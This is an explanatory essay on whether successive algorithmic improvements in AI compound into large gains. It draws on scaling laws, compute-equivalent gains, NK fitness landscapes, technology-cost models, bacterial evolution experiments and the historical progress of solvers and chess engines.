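# Do successive algorithmic improvements add up to large gains in AI capability?

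## What it means for improvements to compound, and how gains are measured

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is improvement in the methods for building AI systems, as distinct from growth in the hardware that runs them. Researchers change the layout of a neural network, the rule that adjusts it during training, or the way they filter the text it learns from. Such a change counts as an algorithmic improvement if it gives a better result with the same amount of computation, or the same result with less computation.

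Most algorithmic improvements are small. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that every leading AI company regularly finds ways to get more from its computing budget, frequently by a factor of about 1.2, sometimes by about 2, and once in a while by about 10. When forecasters multiply gains like these over several years, the totals become enormous. In a 2026 guide to software progress, the research group Epoch AI gave a best guess of tenfold a year. At that rate, the Chinese language model DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than OpenAI's GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. Epoch AI calls this crazy on its face, since the two designs have so much in common.

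The small gains may really multiply to a factor of around a million, or much of that factor may come from better data and bigger training runs, which many estimates lump together with better algorithms. To decide between these explanations, we first need to know what quantity improves in a gain of 1.2 times, and what it would mean for ten such gains to compound.

### Training, compute, loss and benchmarks

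A language model is a neural network, which consists of a large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a recipe for combining them. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In the first stage of training, called pre-training, computers run the network over huge quantities of text and repeatedly make small adjustments to the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers usually follow this with post-training, which consists of shorter rounds that teach the model to follow instructions or reason through a problem.

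Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) approximates pre-training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

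Loss is the number that training pushes down. Take the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, take the negative logarithm, and average over a long text. With natural logarithms, a loss of 3.4 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 3 percent; a loss of 2.5 means about 8 percent. Loss has a floor above zero, because nothing could predict every word of a text it has never seen. Ho and colleagues start from a formula for how loss falls as training grows, known as a scaling law:

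L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the floor. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from data. The fraction containing N is the error from having a finite model, and the fraction containing D is the error from having finite data. Ho and colleagues represent algorithmic progress by increasing N and D in the formula each year, as if better methods gave a model extra parameters and extra text.

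A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, with a marking scheme. The score is usually the percentage of tasks that the model gets right.

### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

A five-point gain on a mathematics benchmark is hard to compare directly with a five-point gain on a general-knowledge quiz. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert both into training compute. If the old method would need an estimated training budget C′ to match the new method's performance with budget C, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. For example, if the old method needs 5 × 10^21 FLOP to match what the new one does with 10^21, the gain is 5. Epoch AI took a similar approach in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, asking how much more pre-training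 compute OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, the company's early reasoning model.

The ratio means little unless both methods are trained optimally, as Davidson and colleagues specify. If a badly tuned baseline wastes half its training compute, a factor of two in the measured gain comes only from tuning. Often nobody has trained the models needed for an exact figure, so researchers can only give a lower bound. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so Davidson and colleagues put the gain on those benchmarks at a factor of more than 20.

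The definition allows the ratio to differ between small and large compute budgets. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the ratio as a function f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. A figure like "5 times" is the value of that function at one budget, relative to one older method, called the reference algorithm.

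Effective compute is the compute a developer used, multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain of the methods. A training run of 10^24 FLOP whose methods are 6 times as efficient as the reference has an effective compute of 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since replaced, by default allowed a fourfold increase in effective compute for further training when a model came near a danger threshold. A developer could use up that allowance by using four times the compute, or by doubling the compute and finding methods twice as efficient.

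### Stacking, supply and feedback

People who say that improvements compound may mean three quite different things.

Compounding may mean stacking, in which the gains multiply when one system contains all the improvements. This is the usual assumption. If one change doubles training efficiency and another triples it, conventional accounting gives a sixfold gain, as Gundlach and colleagues note. They use a car analogy to explain how this accounting can go wrong. A modern car with a Ford Model T engine may run worse than the Model T did, because the engine doesn't fit the other parts. Comparing that car with an unaltered modern car would therefore overstate how much the modern engine contributes. Repeating the comparison for every other part and multiplying the results would make the error worse.

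Or they may mean that researchers will keep finding new gains of similar size. That depends on the supply of remaining ideas and materials, some of which looks finite. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on a series of public datasets and found large gains from the newer ones. But most of those datasets are different selections from the same archive of web pages, and better selection from a fixed archive can produce only limited gains.

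The feedback claim is that each gain speeds up the search for the next. When training takes less compute, a laboratory can run more experiments, and a better model can do some of the research itself. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated a strong form of this claim in 2008.

Any one of the three can hold without the others. Ten gains might multiply perfectly, but researchers might find no more after them. Researchers might find a new remedy for the same defect every year, each giving a 1.2-fold gain on the original system. Supply would then be plentiful, but once a system had one remedy, the rest would add nothing. And cheaper experiments might help a laboratory test ideas faster, which is real feedback, but if the ideas were few and partly cancelled one another, the laboratory would just run out of them sooner.

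The same evidence can also bear on these claims differently. Many past improvements helped more at larger compute budgets. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) treats this as weak evidence against inferring future progress from past progress, which is a point about supply. On feedback, it says the same fact could be used to argue for or against runaway acceleration, depending on the rest of one's model.

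### Ten improvements of 1.2 times

Suppose a laboratory finds ten changes, each of which cuts training cost by a factor of 1.2 when tested alone on the original system. If the gains multiply, the total is 1.2^10, or about 6.2. Each change then removes one sixth of the remaining cost, so a $100 training run would cost $83 after one change, $69 after two, and $16 after all ten.

If the gains add rather than compound, each change contributes 0.2 of the original system's efficiency, however much the system has already improved, and the total is 1 + 10 × 0.2 = 3. The total can be even smaller if the changes overlap. Suppose the ten changes form five pairs, and both changes in a pair remove the same waste. Then only five of them count, and the total is 1.2^5, or about 2.5.

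| Number of improvements | Gains multiply | Gains overlap in pairs | Gains add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 20 | 38 | 6.2 | 5 |
| 50 | 9,100 | 95 | 11 |

Fifty improvements produce a 9,000-fold gain if they multiply and an 11-fold gain if they add, so a forecaster who is wrong about how they combine will be far off. In the overlapping case, the total is smaller than under simple addition at ten improvements but much larger at fifty, because it still grows exponentially, only more slowly. An experiment in which the combined gain falls short of the product of the individual gains therefore doesn't show that gains only add.

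### From efficiency to capability

A compute-equivalent gain measures how much computation a method saves. The resulting gain in ability depends on how steeply performance rises with compute, and the rise is usually shallow. In Amodei's illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20 percent of some set of coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40 percent, and a $100 million model solves 60 percent, so each tenfold increase raises the score by 20 points. On that curve, the ten improvements above would raise the score by about 16 points if they multiply and just under 10 if they add.

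In real measurements, multiplying the input often adds only a fixed amount to the score. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that performance on mathematics contests rises with the logarithm of training length, and that Anthropic sees the same on a wide variety of other tasks. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (November 2026) reports that training compute for leading language models is growing fivefold a year, while the best score on the group's combined capability index has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since reasoning models appeared in late 2024. Loss responds even less to added compute. In small Transformers, the design behind most current language models, Gundlach and colleagues found that the part of the loss above the floor shrinks as compute to the power −0.093. If that held throughout, a thousandfold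 gain in efficiency would roughly halve that part of the loss.

Amodei thinks a difference of a few points, or a few hundredths of loss, can matter a great deal, since another factor of ten might separate an undergraduate's level of skill from a PhD's. He says this is also why companies spend their efficiency savings on training smarter models instead of keeping the money.

Some efficiency gains bring no new capabilities. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's guide cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. This is usually counted as a gain of more than thirty times, but that figure leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, and distillation doesn't produce abilities that larger models lack. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures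 this kind of catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach an already achieved level of capability falls. That rate can be high even if progress at the frontier is much slower.

### How the choice of measure changes the answer

InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further to follow instructions, is an extreme case of a gain that varies by benchmark. Davidson and colleagues put its compute-equivalent gain at more than 3,900 on instruction following and more than 130 on some other language benchmarks, but found no gain on many others, so no single number describes how big an improvement it was. A compute-equivalent gain of 5 on one benchmark is generally worth less than five times the training compute, because extra compute tends to help on most tasks.

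Loss is less narrow, but it has its own limits. Two models' losses are comparable only when measured on the same text, tokenized the same way. Patel and Han wanted to vary the training data, so they had to replace loss with the average of ten fairly easy benchmarks, which was noisier. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that most benchmarks also saturate within years or even months, and addresses this with a statistical model that places many benchmarks on one scale.

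Even on a fixed benchmark, the measured gain can depend on the level of performance chosen. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* cites earlier work on image recognition in which the estimated time for the required compute to halve varied by a factor of ten with the level chosen. The direction of comparison can also matter, since one can ask how much more compute the methods of 2020 would need to match a model from 2024, or how much less the methods of 2024 would need to match a model from 2020. People often treat these as the same number, but they can differ.

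Cost is closer to what a company cares about than a count of operations (FLOP), and it reflects improvements that the count misses. FlashAttention, a way of organising one of the Transformer's main calculations, saves time and energy without changing the number of FLOP, so it lowers cost substantially but shows no gain when progress is measured in FLOP. However, prices also change with hardware and competition. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three yearly rates, one from loss, one from Amodei's guess and one from prices, and they are nearly equal. Because the rates measure such different things, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

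Chess programs are usually measured by Elo, a rating computed from game results. A 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one. A 50-point improvement gives a program an expected score of 57 percent against its old version. Ten such improvements, if they stack fully, add 500 points and raise the expected score against the original version to about 95 percent. Each improvement multiplies the odds by 1.33, so all ten multiply them by about 18. Because the same gains add in Elo points and multiply in odds, saying that gains "only add up" means little unless the unit is given.

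Whether gains appear to compound can depend on how they are measured, as Patel and Han's experiment shows. They combined model designs and datasets from different years and found that adding a design effect and a data effect explained 88 percent of the variation in benchmark scores, which they interpreted as near-independence. Converted into compute, better designs alone gave a gain of 1.24 times a year and better data alone gave 1.51. If the two were independent, together they should have given 1.87, but they gave 1.57. The 88 percent figure covers all the combinations, each trained only once, while the 1.57 figure compares only the oldest pairing with the newest, which is more relevant to whether gains compound.

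## Theory: searching for better designs when the parts interact

In Patel and Han's experiment, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the two separate gains. For other pairs of changes, the combined gain is larger than the product, and simple arithmetic shows how either can happen.

Suppose a program runs for 100 seconds and spends 50 of them in each of two parts. Doubling the speed of either part alone cuts the time to 75 seconds, making the program 1.33 times as fast. Doubling the speed of both cuts it to 50 seconds, making the program twice as fast, which is more than the 1.78 times we get by multiplying the two separate gains. The second change helps more because the untouched part takes up two thirds of the time that remains after the first, so doubling its speed makes the program 1.5 times as fast.

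When changes overlap, multiplying their separate gains overstates the combined gain. If 50 of the 100 seconds are wasted and either of two methods removes all of that waste, each method alone gives a 2-fold gain. The product is 4, but using both methods still gives only a 2-fold gain.

| | One change added to the old system | Product of the two gains | Both changes together | Loss when one change is removed again |
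|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up two separate halves | 1.33 | 1.78 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Removing the same waste | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Researchers often judge a component by removing it from the finished system and measuring how much worse the system gets. This is called an ablation, and the last column gives the results. For the two halves, multiplying the ablation results gives 2.25, which is too high. For the shared waste, it gives 1, which would mean that neither method helped, although the program now runs twice as fast.

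In both cases the changes interact, meaning that the value of one depends on whether the other is present. Biologists call this epistasis. Whether changes seem to interact can depend on the unit, as with Elo points and odds. If we measure the speed-ups of the two halves in seconds, they add. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, found that the way researchers calculate fitness in yeast and bacteria can determine whether two mutations seem to interact. But if a change improves one version of a system and makes another worse, rescaling the results will not hide the interaction, and interactions of this kind can halt a search for better designs.

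### The NK model

In the 1980s the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues built a model of evolution in which they could adjust how much the parts of a design interacted. *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes* (Kauffman and Weinberger, 1989) describes a design as having N parts, each in state 0 or 1. Each part contributes a number between 0 and 1 that depends on its own state and the states of K other parts. The modeller draws this number at random for each combination of those K + 1 states. The design's value is the average of its N contributions.

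The search starts from some design, changes one part at a time, and keeps a change only if the value rises. It ends at a local optimum, a design that no single change improves.

Suppose a design has three parts and K = 0, and the parts contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5 in state 0, and 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in state 1. The design 000 is then worth (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.5)/3, or 0.47. Switching the first part adds 0.10, switching the second adds 0.17 and switching the third adds 0.07, whatever states the other parts are in. All six orders of making these changes lead to 111, which is worth 0.80.

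With K = 2, every contribution depends on all three states, so each of the eight designs needs its own three random numbers. Kauffman and Weinberger give an example:

| Design | Contributions of the three parts | Value | Single changes that improve it lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.47 | 100, 001 |
| 001 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.50 | 011 |
| 010 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.43 | 000, 011, 110 |
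| 011 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.53 | 111 |
| 100 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.83 | none |
| 101 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.40 | 001, 100, 111 |
| 110 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.63 | 100, 111 |
| 111 | 0.7, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.70 | none |

Starting from 000, switching the first part leads straight to the best design, 100. But if the search tries the third part first, that is also an improvement, so it moves to 001. From there, switching the first part would lower the value from 0.50 to 0.40. The search can only improve by moving to 011 and then to 111, where it stops at 0.70. To get from 111 to 100, it would have to switch both the second and third parts, and switching either one alone makes the design worse.

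When every part depends on every other (K = N − 1), any change redraws all the contributions, so the values of neighbouring designs are unrelated. A design is a local optimum if it beats its N neighbours. Each of these N + 1 designs is equally likely to be the best, so the chance of this is 1/(N + 1). There are 2^N designs, so the expected number of local optima is 2^N/(N + 1). That is 2 for three parts, as in the example, and about 3,900 for 16 parts.

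Between the extremes, the number of local optima climbs steeply with K. In simulations with 16 parts, Kauffman and Weinberger found an average of 26 when K was 2, 184 when K was 4 and 1,109 when K was 8. They also ran searches on designs with 96 parts, where a random design is worth 0.5 on average:

| K | Average number of improvements before the search stops | Average value of the final design |
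|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.8 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 45.2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 37.3 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 27.7 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 19.3 | 0.66 |
| 48 | 8.9 | 0.61 |
| 95 | 5.1 | 0.58 |

The final designs are better with a little interaction (K = 2) than with none (K = 0), presumably because parts that depend on each other offer more combinations to choose from. As K rises further, the search stops sooner and at worse designs. In the extreme case, where every part depends on every other, adding parts brings the value of the final design closer to that of a random one. Kauffman called this a complexity catastrophe. The value of the best possible design doesn't seem to fall as parts are added, so excellent designs still exist, but changing one part at a time doesn't find them.

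The model also predicts how quickly further improvements become harder to find. With 96 independent parts, about 48 of the possible changes help at the start, and each success uses up one of them. After ten successes about 38 remain, so finding the next one takes only slightly longer. If all the parts interact, each success roughly halves the share of changes that help, so the number of attempts needed to find the next one roughly doubles. After about five successes, usually none of the possible changes help.

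Real systems are probably less rugged than fully random landscapes. *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* (Hwang, Schmiegelt and colleagues, 2017) reports that such landscapes overstate the ruggedness biologists measure in organisms. It also cites a mathematical result that a landscape has exactly one peak if interactions affect only how much each change helps and never make a helpful change harmful. Diminishing returns alone therefore can't trap a search on a lower peak.

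A single peak can still be very hard to reach. *The computational complexity of progress*, a blog essay on technology, explains an idea from Artem Kaznatcheev, who studies evolution as a kind of computation. Interactions between parts can leave only one narrow uphill path, which has no dead ends but winds through so many dimensions that following it to the peak would take longer than the age of the planet.

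### Designs made of nearly separate blocks

Which parts interact can matter more than how many do. Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, argued in his 1962 essay *The Architecture of Complexity* that most complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that they consist of blocks whose parts affect one another strongly, with only weak links between blocks. Over short periods each block behaves almost independently, and over longer periods the other blocks affect it only through their overall behaviour.

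Simon illustrated the advantage with two watchmakers who build watches of 1,000 parts. The first must assemble each watch in a single sitting, and an interruption makes the unfinished watch fall to pieces. The second builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger group, and joins ten larger groups into a watch. With a 1 percent chance of interruption as each part is added, the first watchmaker completes fewer than 50 watches in every million attempts, while the second completes nine out of ten groups.

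Blocks have a similar effect on search. Suppose a design with 96 parts splits into 32 separate blocks of three, each like the K = 2 example above. Each block has two local optima on average, so the whole design has about 2^32 of them, more than four billion. But an engineer who knows where the blocks begin and end can find the best of nearly 10^29 designs in 256 tests, by testing all eight versions of each block.

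The engineer does have to know the boundaries between blocks. *Analysis of adaptive walks on NK fitness landscapes with different interaction schemes* (Nowak and Krug, 2015) compared searches that changed one part at a time without using any information about which parts interact. When each part interacted with the same number of others, these searches stopped soonest and reached the worst designs if the interactions were arranged in blocks. They did best if each part's partners were chosen at random.

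The ranking reverses for a searcher who can use the structure. Altenberg (1997), in *NK Fitness Landscapes*, reviews proofs about how long it takes to find the very best design. If each part depends only on its K neighbours along a ring, a known method takes time proportional to N, though that time doubles each time K rises by one. If the partners are random and K is 2 or more, the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids explosive running times on the hardest cases. The number of local optima is therefore a poor guide to how hard a system is to improve, since much depends on whether the people improving it can see which parts depend on each other.

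### How linked components slow improvement

The NK model explains why a search might stop. A model from the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, deals with how fast a technology improves while the search is still going. In McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, a technology has n components, each with a cost, and the total cost is their sum. Changing one component also changes the costs of d − 1 others. Each attempt at improvement has four steps:

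1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the d components that it affects, including itself.
3. Draw new random costs for all of them.
4. Keep the new versions if their combined cost is lower than before.

With a single component and costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected cost after t attempts is 1/(1 + t). The chance that a new version is cheaper equals the current cost, so every success makes the next one less likely. Linked components are harder to improve, because their new costs must all be low at the same time. Halving the combined cost of a cluster of d components cuts the chance of a further success by a factor of about 2^d, which is 2 for an isolated component, 8 for a cluster of three and 1,024 for a cluster of ten.

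In the long run, the cost falls in proportion to t^(−1/(γd)), where t is the number of attempts and γ measures how hard it is to find a better version of one component. The exponent doesn't depend on the total number of components. If γ is 1, a thousand times as many attempts cut the cost a thousandfold when d is 1, tenfold when d is 3, and only twofold when d is 10.

This search never gets permanently stuck, because each attempt redraws a whole cluster, but it needs more and more attempts to achieve the same percentage gain. If the cumulative number of attempts doubles every year and d is 3, the cost falls by about 21 percent a year indefinitely. The gains compound at this steady rate only because the number of attempts grows exponentially. The exponent 1/(γd) is a simple version of what growth economists call returns to research.

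Components usually differ in how many others they affect, which creates bottlenecks. A component improves at the rate of the easiest cluster that contains it, and the slowest component eventually makes up most of the cost. If several components are equally slow, their separate advances average out and progress looks steady. McNerney and colleagues found that when one component is very slow, costs stagnate for long periods and occasionally drop sharply. Such a technology can seem to have stopped improving shortly before a big advance.

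The model fits the well-known pattern that, in many industries, costs fall by about 20 percent each time cumulative production doubles, which corresponds to a γd of about 3. But we can't tell from γd alone how much is due to the difficulty of improving a component and how much to the number of links. McNerney and colleagues therefore proposed comparing many technologies, using engineers' charts of which components affect which others. They also note that the model leaves out learning from earlier attempts and changes in the pattern of links. A later review, *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), adds that neither this model nor related ones include the exchange between science and technology.

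### New ideas as ingredients

So far the set of parts has been fixed. Growth economists often assume that each invention also becomes a part for later ones, so every success increases the number of possible designs.

Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) models new ideas as combinations of two existing ones. Ten ideas make 45 possible pairs, 20 make 190, and 40 make 780. If even a small, fixed share of the pairs yields a useful new idea, the stock of ideas eventually grows faster than any exponential. Weitzman concluded that growth would then be limited by people's capacity to develop possible ideas into something usable, rather than by the supply of those ideas.

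Charles Jones, in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023), lets any number of ingredients combine. With n ingredients there are 2^n possible recipes, since each ingredient is either in or out. Jones assumes that the quality of recipes varies at random and that outstanding ones are very rare. If quality follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, the best of about 1,000 recipes (ten ingredients) will have a quality of about 7.5, the best of a million (20 ingredients) about 14, and the best of a trillion (40 ingredients) about 28. The quality of the best recipe grows only roughly in proportion to the number of ingredients, even though the number of recipes grows exponentially. If researchers increase the number of ingredients exponentially, the best recipe improves exponentially as well.

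Jones and Kauffman both count 2^n combinations, but Jones's conclusion is optimistic and Kauffman's is pessimistic because they make different assumptions about search. In Jones's model, the best recipe comes into use, as if someone had checked them all. In Kauffman's NK model, the searcher sees only the designs one change away from the current one. No laboratory can test a trillion combinations, so Jones's result depends on having some way to pick out the promising ones.

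The order of discovery also matters. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* describes a simulation by Arthur and Polak in which simple logic circuits combined into more complex ones. The complex circuits never appeared unless circuits of intermediate complexity had come first. *The computational complexity of progress* gives deep learning as an example where the intermediate steps came from outside the field. Video games created a market for cheap graphics chips, which later made it practical to train large neural networks. On this account, AI researchers couldn't have made that training practical just by improving the parts they already had.

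### Sixty thousand generations of bacteria

Bacteria let researchers watch thousands of small improvements accumulate under constant conditions, which few technologies allow. Since 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski and his colleagues have kept 12 populations of *Escherichia coli* in flasks with a limited supply of sugar. Each day they move one hundredth of each population to fresh liquid, where it grows for about 6.6 generations. They also freeze samples, so they can later thaw old bacteria and let them compete with new ones. Fitness here is the ratio of the two strains' growth rates while they share a flask.

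Fitness rose quickly at first and then more slowly. An analysis of the first 50,000 generations fitted two curves to the data. One had a ceiling at 1.70 times the ancestor's fitness. The other was a power law, which keeps slowing down but has no ceiling:

w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095

Here w is fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations. According to this curve, fitness rose by 26 percent in the first 2,000 generations. Later, each doubling of t adds only about 7 percent.

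Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, tested both curves on generations that neither had been fitted to. They ran more than 1,100 competitions with samples from nine of the populations. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the curve with a ceiling predicted a fitness gain of 1.3 percent, and the power law predicted 3.9 percent. The measured gain was 5.1 percent, and all nine populations had improved. Fitness rose slightly more in the second half of that period than in the first, but the difference could have been due to chance.

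The slowing has at least two causes. Beneficial mutations help less in bacteria that are already fit, and different beneficial mutations compete with one another before any can take over the population. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* reports that a simple model with just these two features produces a power law. So mutations interact, mostly by reducing one another's benefits, but fitness has kept rising. This is closer to the design-complexity model than to an NK landscape with highly interdependent parts, where the search would have ended after a few steps.

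A ceiling higher than 1.70 may still exist. The power law reaches only about 2.3 after a million generations, so very slow growth and a distant ceiling differ little in practice. The measure is also narrow. As *The stagnation paradox* points out, a strain that wins a competition in a shared flask doesn't necessarily do better when it grows alone, and the evolved populations produced fewer cells than their ancestor when researchers grew them separately.

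Among the exceptions, some populations evolved much higher mutation rates, and their fitness then rose faster. One gained the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical that had always been in the liquid but that the ancestor couldn't use. Lenski and colleagues left that population out of the comparison because their standard test no longer worked on it.

### Ways around a local optimum

One reply to the pessimistic reading of the NK model is that large systems offer many ways to improve a design. A search gets stuck at a design with N parts only if all N possible single-part changes make it worse. Even on a fully random landscape, that is true of just one design in 97 when there are 96 parts. However, improvements become scarcer as a search reaches better designs, and in the simulations it still stopped after about five steps. The reply is stronger when K, the number of other parts each part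 depends on, is small. Kauffman and Weinberger found that adding parts then doesn't make the final designs worse. With K = 2, the best local optima also lie close together, so a search that stops at one of them is often near a better one.

Engineers can also change several parts at once. In the three-part example, switching two parts together changes 111 directly to 100. With 96 parts there are 4,560 possible pairs and 142,880 possible triples, so trying combinations blindly soon takes a great many trials. But engineers seldom try changes blindly. If a new component makes a system worse, they can usually find out which neighbouring component no longer fits and adjust that one. The NK search would reject the new component immediately, and this is the main way it understates what engineers can do.

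A third possibility is to redraw the boundaries between parts. Altenberg describes an experiment in which a simulated genome started small and gained new genes only if they raised its fitness. As the genome improved, the genes that passed this test tended to affect few functions. The resulting designs were far better than the best designs on ordinary NK landscapes with the same pattern of links. Cutting the number of links also raises the long-run rate of improvement in the design-complexity model. Standard software interfaces have a similar effect, because they let a programmer rewrite the code on one side without changing the other.

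Finally, a designer can start again from somewhere else. If the search always takes the best available step, five of the eight starting points in the three-part example lead to the best design, so three random starts would miss it only about 5 percent of the time. Restarts help much less in large systems. With 96 parts and K = 8, the final designs average 0.68 and differ from one another by about 0.02, so the best of a hundred searches would score about 0.73. To do much better, a designer needs to use what people learned from the earlier attempt.

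If AI systems do the searching, better systems might also search more widely. In *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, niplav simulated a searcher that could examine a larger region around its current design as it became more capable. In 9 of 14 runs, its ability jumped at some point after the first step, when the region grew large enough to include a much better design. This is weak evidence because the landscape of possible designs came from a method for drawing artificial mountains, each setting was run only once, and niplav later wrote that they no longer really endorsed the post.

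### Where the models disagree

The models make different predictions about a field that keeps its research effort constant. When the parts have many strong interactions, the NK model predicts that the waiting time will roughly double with each success until successes stop. The design-complexity model predicts that cost will keep falling as a power law of the number of attempts. If progress comes mainly from new combinations, improvement should continue at the same pace or accelerate for as long as researchers can keep up with the testing.

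Another comparison is between teams that start from the same system and work independently. If strong interactions trap their searches, the teams should end up with different designs of unequal quality, and moving a component from one team's system to another's should often do harm. If the parts are nearly independent, a good component should help in any team's system. For neural networks, researchers can check this directly by combining changes and then removing them.

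The design-complexity model also predicts that technologies with fewer links between components will improve faster for the same number of attempts, and that progress will be jerky when there is one dominant bottleneck. Nowak and Krug's simulations showed that in a plain NK landscape, arranging the same number of links into separate blocks gives no such advantage to someone who changes one part at a time.

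The clearest test is to replace or retune several parts together when progress has stalled. If the cause is a local optimum, this should bring a new run of gains, including from some changes that had failed before. If the cause is a shortage of better components, retuning the old ones will recover little, and further progress will require a new one.

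## The historical record: solvers, classic algorithms and chess engines

Old programs usually still run, so researchers can measure algorithmic progress by comparing old and new programs on the same computer. Optimisation software and chess engines are good cases for checking whether gains add up, because they have improved for decades, mostly through small changes, and people have compared their versions many times.

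### Six domains compared with hardware

Grace (2013) collected this kind of evidence in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. MIRI wanted the data to help explain the economics of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves its own software. Grace reasoned that if future minds are software, they may improve as fast as their algorithms can, so the history of existing algorithms is a natural place to start.

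"Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains" (Katja Grace, 2013) draws on competition results, rating lists and published comparisons. Where hardware had changed, Grace estimated its contribution and subtracted it from the total. Algorithmic gains were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as hardware gains. This comparison makes most sense on a logarithmic scale: if faster machines made a program 100 times as fast, better algorithms would have made it another 10 to 100 times as fast. Chess programs, for example, gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and about half of that seems to have come from hardware.

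Grace describes most of the improvement as incremental and fairly smooth over several years, but shorter periods look rougher. Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solvers decide whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false, which is useful for checking chip designs, among other things. Grace compared the best times on 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in consecutive competitions. Average solving time fell by 13 percent a year from 2007 to 2009 and by 36 percent a year from 2009 to 2011. Times improved by 9 percent a year on problems that had taken less than a second and by 24 percent a year on those that had taken more than 100 seconds. If times improve faster on harder problems, progress on any one problem should slow as it becomes easy.

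It is often unclear how much progress came from hardware and how much from algorithms. One Swedish chess rating list moved to faster computers in 2008, just as a much stronger engine took the lead, so both changes contributed to the jump in its ratings. The record for factoring large numbers grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades, but the computing time used to set the records also grew about 10,000-fold. Grace's figures for physics simulations come from a report that argued for funding such simulations.

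The choice of test problems can also distort estimates of progress. The SAT researcher João Marques-Silva published a table of solving times to illustrate fast progress. One problem in it took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, but no solver in the table could solve another, called c6288. Grace's summary puts SAT progress at 5 to 15 percent a year, but the averages in her tables run from 12 to 29 percent. She called the report a collection of first glances, so the 50 to 100 percent figure is best treated as preliminary.

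### Optimisation solvers

Solving a linear program means choosing quantities that give the cheapest plan within a list of constraints, where the cost is a weighted sum of the quantities and each constraint is a limit on such a sum. A refinery might use one to decide how much of each type of crude oil to buy. In a mixed-integer program, some of the quantities must be whole numbers, for instance because a company can't build part of a factory. Solvers usually start by ignoring the whole-number rule. If the best plan then includes 0.4 of a factory, the solver splits the problem into one version with the factory and one without, and treats each the same way. It drops any version that can't lead to a cheaper plan than the best whole-number plan found so far. This procedure is called branch-and-bound.

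Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, recalls that by the mid-1980s people thought linear programming software had matured as far as it would. The standard method, the simplex algorithm, dated from 1947, and the basic form of the programs had hardly changed since the early 1970s. Then in 1984 Narendra Karmarkar published a very different method that worked in practice. It led to a new family, the barrier algorithms, and revived interest in simplex.

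Bixby, who co-founded the companies behind the solvers CPLEX and Gurobi, found that better algorithms made CPLEX's linear programming code about 3,300 times as fast between 1988 and 2004. Better machines contributed another factor of 1,600, for a combined speedup of more than five million times. For each problem, Bixby counted the fastest of three algorithms, so part of the gain came from having several to choose from.

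Grace reports that Bixby compared CPLEX versions released between 1991 and 2007 on 1,852 real-world mixed-integer programs. Speed roughly doubled every year, although some versions brought more than five times as much progress as others.

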